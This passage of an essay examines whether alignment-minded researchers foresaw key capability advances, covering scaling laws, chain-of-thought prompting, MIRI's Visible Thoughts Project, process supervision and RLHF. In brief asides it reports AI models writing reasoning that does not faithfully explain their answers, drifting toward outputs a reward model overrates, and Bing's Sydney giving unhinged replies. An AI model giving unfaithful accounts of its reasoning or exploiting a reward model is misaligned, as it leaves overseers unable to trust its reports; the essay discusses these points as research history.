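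The difference mattered a great deal in practice. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and was cheaper to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. Following Kaplan's paper and the example of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI announced in 2020, several companies had been building models that were too large for the data they used.

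The OpenAI paper's most original and practical advice was substantially wrong, and researchers at another lab corrected it two years later. This makes it harder to believe that the OpenAI researchers understood scaling better than other experts. Still, the faulty advice pointed the industry towards larger models, which did turn out to be much more capable, though more data would have made them better still.

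Later work has refined Hoffmann's rule more than overturned it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, questioned the estimates from the fitted formula, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined the rule again. The rule also accounts only for training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more data than the rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run.

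The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how scaling laws can help a lab. Tuning such a large model by trial and error was impractical. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code by fitting a scaling law to smaller models, some of which had used only a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate. But loss is a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear. In Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that abilities such as arithmetic can arrive very abruptly.

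Scaling has also spread beyond the kind of training that Kaplan and Hoffmann studied. Amodei said in a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei*) that pre-training on text was still producing gains, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Outsiders therefore have to trust Amodei on some of this, although he pointed out that other companies had published similar curves for mathematics contests.

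### Did concern about safety lead them to it?

Several people involved with the OpenAI paper certainly cared about safety. Amodei had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper. When he and his sister Daniela described Anthropic's founding group to the Future of Life Institute, they listed that paper among its members' earlier work, along with GPT-3 and scaling laws. Jeffrey Wu, who helped prepare the text datasets, was later one of the alignment-motivated researchers on another OpenAI project, according to *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment work at the labs by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021. There is less evidence about the views of those who mainly built the code and datasets, such as Alec Radford, Rewon Child and Scott Gray.

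The paper doesn't present scaling laws as safety research. Its introduction and discussion are about language modelling, and they compare the new formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules. The acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, both known for safety research, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. Kaplan later received some funding from Open Philanthropy, as he and his co-authors disclosed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). These connections show that the authors knew people who worried about AI, but not that this was why they studied scaling.

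A recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders provides better evidence. Kaplan, asked why he worked on AI, joked that he had been doing physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei recalled showing him results from AI models until he agreed that the models were very general. But another co-founder said the scaling work had belonged to the safety team that Amodei started at OpenAI, and that the team had thought forecasting AI trends was important for getting people to take the team, and safety, seriously. Amodei confirmed this.

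That is a first-hand statement that safety concerns were one reason for the research. The speakers were recalling events from years before, and the founders of a safety-focused company may remember their early work as safety work. But there is no particular reason to doubt them, and a team that expects dangerous AI would want to know how quickly AI is improving.

A researcher can want to forecast AI without using alignment theory to do it, however, and Amodei's own explanation of how he came to believe in scaling has little to do with alignment. In late 2014 he joined Andrew Ng's group at Baidu, which had plenty of data and computing hardware and asked him to build the best speech recognition system he could. As he added layers, trained for longer and changed the amount of data, he noticed that the system kept improving in a consistent way. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was "almost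 like beginner's luck", because he was new to the field and didn't know that other people weren't thinking about it the same way. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he added that he and his colleagues hadn't measured anything precisely at the time.

Before Amodei worked in AI, he had read some of Yudkowsky's early writing online and thought it seemed far away. On his account, these alignment ideas didn't lead him to scaling. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". This persuaded Amodei that what he had seen in speech recognition was general, and he then saw the same pattern in robotics and in a video game. When Patel asked why he had drawn the larger conclusion and others hadn't, he said he didn't know, and that his obsession with that direction "may just have been random".

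Hestness and colleagues, who made the earlier discovery at Baidu, listed among their predecessors a speech recognition paper that Amodei led while working there. The paper showed power-law gains from more data. If Amodei was early to scaling laws, it was as an engineer at Baidu, doing the kind of experiments that its researchers later did more systematically.

Amodei's belief in scaling does not fit well with the argument that mainstream researchers tinker while alignment researchers think. He said he was "just fiddling with some dials", and he learned from it that clever new methods matter much less than people in the field supposed. He set this out in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He recalled that it listed seven things that matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an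 objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two concerning numerical stability. An alignment researcher might have had something to say about the objective, but nothing on the list requires a theory of agents or their goals.

The document would be excellent evidence of when he held this view, but he has never released it. He dates it to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in 2018. *What just happened?* also dates it to about 2018. Either date is before the OpenAI paper and early enough to count in his favour, though later than Sutskever's remark and probably later than the Baidu paper.

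Amodei's accounts of how certain he was also vary. He told Lex Fridman that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017, told a16z that GPT-2 convinced him in 2019, and said in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he gave it a 50 percent chance. These accounts can be consistent if he was talking about different claims, such as "larger models improve" and "larger models will become generally intelligent", though a vaguer claim would have been easier to believe early.

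### Gwern Branwen's essay

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, working outside the labs, also recognized the importance of scaling. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) argued that neural networks generalize and gain new abilities as they are trained with more data and compute, and that GPT-3 had shown this. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper.

Many readers disagreed with Branwen about GPT-3. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that people had scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores, and that the consensus was that the paper was disappointing. He thought his own reading had held up, and it has. He read the same public paper as everyone else, so his advantage must have come from how he interpreted it.

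However, Branwen interpreted the result after OpenAI had produced it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he says GPT-3's continued gains surprised most people, including him. He has also credited the underlying idea to Sutskever and two older figures, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sutskever might have been the first to hold the view, and that several people, including Branwen and Rich Sutton, had reached similar conclusions around the same time. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more compute beat human cleverness.

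Branwen was an outsider who made a correct forecast, but he is a poor example of an alignment researcher with a distinctive view. He has long taken AI risk seriously, but his argument in the essay is about how neural networks learn, and most of the people he and Amodei credit came to the idea through mainstream AI.

### A method or a bet?

Researchers in industry and academia used scaling laws before OpenAI's safety team did. Baidu's researchers had the curves in 2017, but Baidu did not build GPT-3. Perhaps the willingness to act on the curves was rare, in which case the safety team's insight would have been about which research direction to pursue.

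A formula alone couldn't justify such a bet, because a falling loss means better predictions of text, and nobody could be sure that better predictions would bring useful abilities. Kaplan and colleagues listed this as an open question, though they suspected that abilities might seem to change suddenly even as loss improved smoothly. Amodei says GPT-1 did the most to convince him about language, because a model trained only to predict text could learn other tasks after a little more training. According to *What just happened?*, GPT-1 was mainly the work of Radford and Sutskever. The evidence that made language models look like a good bet therefore came from ordinary capabilities research.

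Safety did give Amodei a reason to bet on scaling. *What just happened?* quotes him telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He said this before GPT-3 succeeded, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he has said afterward. The history also says he argued that better safety research needed more capable models, and that he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Its author believes he was also trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

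Other people at the labs who worried about AI were early believers too. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, told its safety team in 2019 that he expected AGI in about six years, for reasons similar to Amodei's. *What just happened?* says that almost nobody else at DeepMind seemed sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. If that is accurate, people concerned about AGI were ahead of most of their colleagues on the most important strategic question in the field.

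It seems more likely that safety-minded researchers were better judges of scaling because they took AGI seriously than because they thought about alignment. Anyone who thinks AGI might come soon has reason to worry about it and to ask whether existing methods could get there. Sutskever came to the same belief as a mainstream researcher trying to build AGI. And if alignment theory were the source, its most dedicated practitioners should have been the keenest on scaling, yet MIRI spent those years looking for foundations that would avoid gradient descent altogether. Christiano did expect that AGI might come from methods much like existing ones, but *What just happened?* reports, as its author's understanding, that he opposed the strategy of scaling up language models for the sake of alignment research.

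It is uncertain how long others would have taken to make the same bet. OpenAI's largest language model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020, with GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues list models of comparable size from several other organizations by early 2022, but the largest, at 530 billion parameters, was only about three times the size of GPT-3. Branwen argued in later forum comments that the companies with enough money were imitating OpenAI without really believing in scaling. A reader replied that models had been getting bigger without OpenAI and that hardware was getting cheaper. Both points seem fair. Other companies could build such models within two years of seeing one, but we can't infer from this how long they would have waited for somebody else to go first. OpenAI's lead may have been one year or several, and either way it changed the course of the industry.

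The bet on scaling is therefore a better candidate for special insight than the formula, mainly because it was important and few people made it. But it is only one bet, and Amodei's other expectations were less accurate. After GPT-3, he suspected that language models had already learned most of what there was to learn about language, and that it might be more efficient to add as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. Reinforcement learning did become important later, but plain scaling kept working longer than he expected. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had been wrong about most things, and that being right about 10 percent of them "sets you head and shoulders above many people".

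## Did safety-minded researchers find chain-of-thought reasoning first?

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and it often improves the answer. Anyone who could type a question into a large enough model could have discovered this at almost no cost, so it is a fairer test of outsiders than the bet on scaling. Between 2020 and 2022, players of a computer game, writers on LessWrong, MIRI, OpenAI and Google all worked on some version of the idea.

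### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If the first token after a question has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in one pass. If it writes intermediate results first, it can use them to calculate the next token, much as a person uses scratch paper.

Suppose that a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this as their opening example. The model saw a similar problem with its solution first. When that solution gave only the answer, the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When the solution also showed the reasoning, the model wrote out reasoning of its own:

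23 − 20 = 3

3 + 6 = 9

It then gave the right answer, 9. Both calculations are easy, and the model could read the result of the first when it did the second.

Wei and colleagues, who worked at Google, also tested other explanations. Perhaps the model only needed more time, or the reasoning reminded it of relevant facts. They took LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and gave it problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Then they varied what it wrote besides the answer:

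| What the model wrote | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 6.5% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

Having the model write a row of dots before its answer gave it more computation but no useful text to draw on, and made no difference. Reasoning written after the answer made no difference either, because the answer was already fixed. Writing an equation first helped on simpler problems, but most of the problems tested were too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step.

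The method also needs a large model. With PaLM, another Google model, it raised the score on GSM8K from 17.9 to 56.9 percent at 540 billion parameters and from 9.6 to 29.9 percent at 62 billion. At 8 billion parameters the score fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. Someone who tried the method on GPT-2, which was smaller still, would probably have decided it was useless. So hardly anyone could have discovered it by prompting before people outside OpenAI began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

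### Word problems and AI Dungeon

Training a system on written reasoning is an older idea. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues wanted a system to solve algebra word problems. Learning to go straight from question to answer was very hard because the operations in between could be arbitrarily complicated, so they had the system write a rationale that reached the answer in small steps, using a mixture of ordinary language and mathematics. They trained it on a dataset they built of 100,000 questions with answers and rationales. All four authors had Google addresses, and their stated reasons were about solving the problems. Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering the use of natural-language steps for such problems, and note that researchers who taught networks to write or execute computer programs had used intermediate steps even earlier.

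In 2020, people discovered that GPT-3 could do something similar without special training. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. By July, players and other early users had noticed that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems but could get them right if the user wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. A Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, posted such dialogues, including one in which GPT-3 checked the possible answers one by one. These people weren't trying to align AI, and as far as anyone knows they weren't trying to advance AI research either.

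The discovery soon reached the alignment community. In a LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) used a dialogue to guide GPT-3 through mathematical problems step by step. The word "amplify" probably refers to Paul Christiano's proposal for supervising very capable AI, in which people break a hard question into easier ones that AI assistants can answer (amplification), then train a new system to produce the combined answer directly (distillation). A reader of Robertson's post suggested adding a distillation step, in which GPT-3 would first work through an algorithm in dialogue and then write code for it.

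An alignment idea may therefore have helped Robertson see why the trick mattered. But one participant in the discussion said that finding the right prompts to make it work wasn't trivial and that they had almost quit several times.

### A general prompt, mostly untested

In these early demonstrations, a person had to lead GPT-3 through each problem. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) proposed using a general phrase instead. Reynolds and McDonell thought that GPT-3 already knew many procedures for working through problems, so such a phrase might be enough to start one. One of their phrases was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

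They also explained that the method should work because it gives the model scratch space, which it lacks when it must answer a question with its next token. They suspected that this lack was part of the reason GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of the MMLU test. They didn't claim to have invented the method. They credited KaryoKleptid, Robertson and Branwen among others, and described their work as a modest step towards formalizing what users had been sharing on blogs and social media.

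Their evidence was thin. They never measured whether asking for steps improved accuracy. In one example, they gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x × x and asked for f(f(3)), followed by the phrase about splitting the problem into steps. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) = 9 but then answered 27 instead of 81. Their only measured experiment was on translation from French to English, where a very simple prompt without examples did better than the standard prompt with ten.

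Reynolds and McDonell warned that the model must not give its verdict too early, because everything it writes afterwards will only rationalize that verdict. For this they cited "Rationalization", a 2007 LessWrong essay by Yudkowsky. Wei and colleagues later confirmed the point when they found that reasoning written after the answer didn't help. An idea from the alignment community had turned out to be right about language models, but the essay is about how people deceive themselves, and anyone who knew that GPT-3 wrote from left to right could have worked out that later text wouldn't improve an earlier answer.

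It is hard to say whether *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* counts as alignment research. Its authors clearly knew the alignment community's writing. Besides Yudkowsky and Robertson, they cited an essay by Leo Gao on building AGI from language models, and one of their sample prompts asks what humankind should do to ensure that AGI is aligned. They listed debate, also the name of an alignment proposal, among the procedures that could use scratch space, and they mentioned safety as a reason to test models in games. However, their stated aim was to control language models and measure their abilities properly, which many researchers with no interest in alignment also wanted to do.

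### What MIRI wanted from visible thoughts

MIRI's purpose was more clearly alignment. On 29 November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, with a budget of $1.2 million, to test whether training language models to write out their thoughts would make the models easier to understand. Soares wrote in the announcement that the models might also become more capable, but that this was "not the goal".

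The project used text adventures, the same sort of game in which players had found the trick a year earlier. MIRI wanted authors to write long adventures and record what they were thinking as they decided what should happen next. In the sample it published, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout in the distance. The author writes in the notes that the shout came from another student, a Fire mage called Morven, who has just discovered a zombie, and that the player's roommate will recognize Morven's voice but won't know about the zombie. The roommate's next line follows from these notes.

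MIRI planned to train a model like GPT-3 in two modes. In the first, it would read the story so far and predict the author's next thought. In the second, it would read the story and the thought and write the next passage. If this worked, an observer with no training should be able to predict what would happen next in the story, and sometimes explain why something had happened. An operator who disliked the plot could change it in a controllable way by editing the thoughts. For example, if someone edited the thoughts so that Morven had only dropped a tray, there should be no zombie when the player went to look.

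This is a different goal from getting higher scores. If a model solved twice as many problems after writing nonsense, a company would be delighted, but the result would be worthless to MIRI. MIRI would have succeeded if a model told stories no better than before but revealed exactly how it had planned them. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted higher scores. They mentioned that a chain of thought offers a window into a model's behaviour and can help people find mistakes, but said that for their purposes interpretability was "just a side effect".

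MIRI's goal has proved harder to reach than theirs. A model can learn to write plausible thoughts and plausible answers separately, so that the thoughts don't explain the answers. MIRI wanted to check for this by editing the thoughts and seeing whether the story changed. In July 2026, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that written reasoning improves results but isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

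MIRI also thought the project might produce a capability insight. Soares wrote that models trained this way might write more coherent stories, sustain tension and keep track of the state of the story's world. He added that the habit would have to generalize beyond stories to help align AGI. MIRI's policy was that a project with plausible implications for capabilities should begin in private, and it had tried to run this one that way in mid-2021. MIRI made the project public because the work was too slow, other people were publishing related results, and the likely capability gains seemed relatively modest.

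This is a rare chance to see an idea that MIRI had thought worth keeping secret. MIRI was right that training a model to write its thoughts might make it more capable. Later results suggest it also guessed correctly that the model would need to be more like GPT-3 than GPT-2. But the secrecy can't have protected much. Ling and colleagues had published a way of training on written reasoning four years earlier, and the players, Robertson, and Reynolds and McDonell had all described how to get GPT-3 to reason in steps. MIRI also expected gains mainly in storytelling, and its announcement doesn't mention arithmetic or logic, where the gains turned out to be largest.

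MIRI also made the task very laborious. It wanted about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, which it estimated would total 30 million words and take 20 years of writers' time. It thought the writers would need to be unusually good at observing their own thinking. The project was never easy to staff. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024.

### OpenAI and Google measure the gain

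Several mainstream results appeared within a few months of MIRI's announcement. In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of math problems with step-by-step solutions. They trained GPT-3 further on these examples, which is called fine-tuning, and it then solved about 33 percent of the test problems. They reached 55 percent by also training a verifier, a model that judges which of many candidate solutions is most likely to be right.

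At almost the same time as MIRI's announcement, Maxwell Nye and colleagues published a paper on what they called scratchpads. Their language models predicted the output of Python programs better when they first wrote down the intermediate result of each line. With scratchpads, the models could also add numbers of up to ten digits. The work used both fine-tuning and prompting, with an emphasis on programs. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places it before chain of thought.

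In January 2022 Wei and colleagues combined two existing ideas, written rationales and prompting with a few examples. They wrote step-by-step solutions to eight word problems and put them in front of each question. With this prompt and no additional training, PaLM scored 56.9 percent on GSM8K, narrowly beating OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier. The wording of the examples mattered little for arithmetic. Two of Wei's co-authors wrote their own versions, which also worked, as did solutions by crowd workers with no background in machine learning. Eight ordinary solutions were enough for this purpose, whereas MIRI had been looking for hard-to-find authors to write millions of words.

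In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" after a question could be enough to get a model to reason, without the eight solutions. They prompted the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to turn it into an answer that a program could check. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K.

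The gains were smaller or absent elsewhere. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Worked examples still did better than the phrase alone, reaching 93 percent on MultiArith. But the phrase required no examples and helped with many kinds of problems. It was very similar to the one Reynolds and McDonell had proposed 15 months earlier. Kojima and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo and Google, tested theirs on 12 datasets with 17 models in all, which is probably why other researchers took it seriously.

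### Rewarding each step

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. A third of them go swimming, another third go into a cave to eat, and the model had to say how many are still sunbathing. It calculated that 12 had gone swimming and 12 had gone to eat, and then answered 12 without subtracting anything. The answer was right only because all three groups were the same size.

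This is a problem for anyone training a verifier. Under outcome supervision, a verifier learns from whether the final answer is correct, so the penguin solution would teach it to accept faulty reasoning. Process supervision instead trains it on a judgement of every step, and a careful judge would reject the solution's last step. Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people check individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems and trained a verifier to predict these judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve finished models, puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8 percent and notes that the human labels took a lot of work.

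To make a closer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used a large verifier instead of people to label solutions. They collected between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem from a smaller model, then trained verifiers on the same solutions with labels from the large verifier's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, or an automatic check of the final answer. Judging each step gave the best results however many solutions they used. The automatic check did worst, partly because some solutions that passed it had reached the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues suspected that such solutions were more common in their dataset than they would be in most tasks, so they considered the large verifier's judgement of whole solutions the more relevant comparison.

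Process supervision has a better claim to an origin in alignment than prompting does. OpenAI presented it as an alignment method as well as a way to improve accuracy, because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The alignment rationale predated Lightman's paper. In 2021 MIRI described a class of alignment proposals in which people would train an AI's thoughts against the thoughts of actual humans, and named Christiano, Olah and Leike among those whose plans relied on thoughts that people could read. Leike, by then at OpenAI, co-authored the paper. So did Cobbe, whose earlier verifiers had no obvious connection to alignment and were the starting point for the new ones, so the paper seems to have drawn on both alignment research and other work.

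It is less clear how much process supervision matters. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step-by-step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This is a reason to doubt that step-by-step labels are essential. The paper concludes that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the training algorithms are probably the cause. A polynomial factor can still mean much more data, so companies might reasonably pay for step-by-step labels anyway. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether or how it used process supervision to train o1, its first model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek trained its rival model, R1, mainly with rewards for correct final answers.

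### Would the method have come later without alignment researchers?

Ling and colleagues were the first to have a model write out its reasoning in words by training it, and the players were the first to do so by prompting, so nobody in the alignment community was first. The community did recognize the idea's value early. Reynolds and McDonell, if they count as part of it, explained the method and proposed a general prompt about nine months before the scratchpad paper and eleven months before Wei's. Both leads are much longer than Ana's two months in the invented example.

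There is little sign that this early recognition influenced the labs. Wei and colleagues credit Ling, Cobbe and Nye for the idea of intermediate steps, and cite Reynolds and McDonell only on how much a model's performance can depend on the wording of its examples. One of Wei's co-authors, Maarten Bosma, had also worked on the scratchpad paper, and Wei and colleagues thank at least three more of its authors for advice or discussions. Some of these people may have seen the players' dialogues or read LessWrong, but they could easily have got the idea from their own field. Google would probably have published at about the same time even if no alignment researcher had written about it.

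The players' success is also a problem for the strong reading. They found the trick within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, which left alignment theorists almost no time to find it first. The players needed curiosity, patience and access to a large model but, as far as we can tell, no theory of agents or goals.

Yet a year and a half passed between the players' discovery and Wei's paper, even though the idea was public and anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested it cheaply. This supports leogao's argument, in the 2024 dispute, that researchers ignore most ideas until there is strong experimental evidence for them. Robertson, Reynolds and McDonell may have had better judgement than the many academics who overlooked the method. If so, alignment thinking could have contributed, because people who already hoped to make AI safe by breaking hard questions into smaller ones had a reason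 to notice when GPT-3 began to do it. But breaking a problem into parts is also long-standing advice in mathematics and programming, and Wei and colleagues introduced their method by describing how a person solves a word problem.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is clearly important. It more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K without further training, and companies now train their leading models to reason this way before they answer. MIRI, which had the clearest alignment motive in 2021, didn't foresee its importance. Soares expected modest gains. He wrote that he had little hope for the alignment plans that visible thoughts were supposed to test, but he wanted to gather evidence about them anyway.

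## Did RLHF show special insight, or only that safety researchers worked at the labs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of alignment research that made AI more capable. Well-known alignment researchers worked on it years before it had much commercial value, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. By 2023 it was also part of how GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were trained. But most of these researchers worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, so it is hard to separate the value of their ideas from their ability and the advantages of working there.

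### Learning a reward from people

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable rule. Writing one would be difficult even for scrambling an egg, because the rule would have to work from a robot's sensor readings.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples of behaviour instead. Their method repeats three steps:

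1. A person watches two short video clips of the system's attempts and picks the better one.
2. A neural network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
3. The system practises, using reinforcement learning to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model's scores are also predictions. If it gives one clip a score of a and another a score of b, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

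1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 50 percent if the two scores are equal, and about 73 percent if the first clip's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip. With 700 comparisons, the system did nearly as well on standard robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward. The results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned to play most of the games but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

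One of the experiments supports the argument that correcting a wrong goal can also improve performance. When people gave all their comparisons at the start of training, a system learning Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system learns. That feedback corrects the goal and also makes the system play better.

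### What InstructGPT could do that GPT-3 couldn't

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what the user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments, which is how a web page might well continue.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. This was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the team could collect a lot of data from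 roughly 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the language model then trained by reinforcement learning to maximize

reward − β × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, q is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and β sets how much the difference matters. The second term discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

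Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Training the full-sized model with reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

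A common reply is that RLHF added no capability and only made an existing one usable. The same paper provides good evidence for this. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting. On several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, RLHF made the model worse. The team called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training.

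If we measure capability by the hardest task an expert prompter can get a model to do, RLHF contributed little at this stage. But most customers aren't experts, and a model that answers plain requests can do more for them. An idea that makes capable systems cheaper can also count as a capability insight. OpenAI's team thought that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A company gains something if it can satisfy its customers with a model a hundredth of the size, even if that model has no new knowledge.

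### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He still stood behind the work and wasn't persuaded that its overall effect had been negative, but he rejected the idea that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment. He also doubted that RLHF had been very important to ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues.

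One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought other people would have used RLHF anyway. The participant credited ChatGPT to the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and said Schulman would "pretty obviously" have used RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted RLHF, the participant thought, the most likely reason would have been that a cruder method worked just as well.

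Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano, and Richard Ngo later wrote that Habryka had explained well why Christiano's defence was suspect. Part of the debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was about whether supervised learning would have been good enough. Critics said that OpenAI had probably already collected supervised data for ChatGPT, as it had for InstructGPT, and that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF. Defenders said that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

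The InstructGPT results support the critics on the narrower point. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that it had not merely learned to please the people who trained it. *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of alignment work at the labs, mistakenly cites the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as if RLHF had beaten supervised learning on a model 100 times larger. The larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, without supervised fine-tuning.

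But Christiano's claim was about ChatGPT's effect on the world, and a somewhat worse chatbot might still have caused a sensation. Ngo's other example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which gave some unhinged replies. If Ngo is right that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, the example helps both sides. It suggests that RLHF made chatbots much better behaved, but also that a large company would have launched one without it and then had an urgent reason to look for something like it.

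The participants also disagreed about the money. One critic thought it wasn't crazy to attribute $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT. By one guess in the same discussion, total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so ChatGPT's share would have been 2 to 5 percent. That is a large effect for one product, but only some of it can be due to RLHF. With hindsight $10 billion looks low, because companies have since spent far more on chatbots and the models behind them, but it is no easier to say how much of that later spending depended on how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

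Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realized their mistake. This argument doesn't depend on RLHF being unimportant, and it implies that RLHF could bring progress forward. It may be a reason to think that RLHF did no harm, but it doesn't show that the idea was easy to find.

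### Ngo's history of three labs

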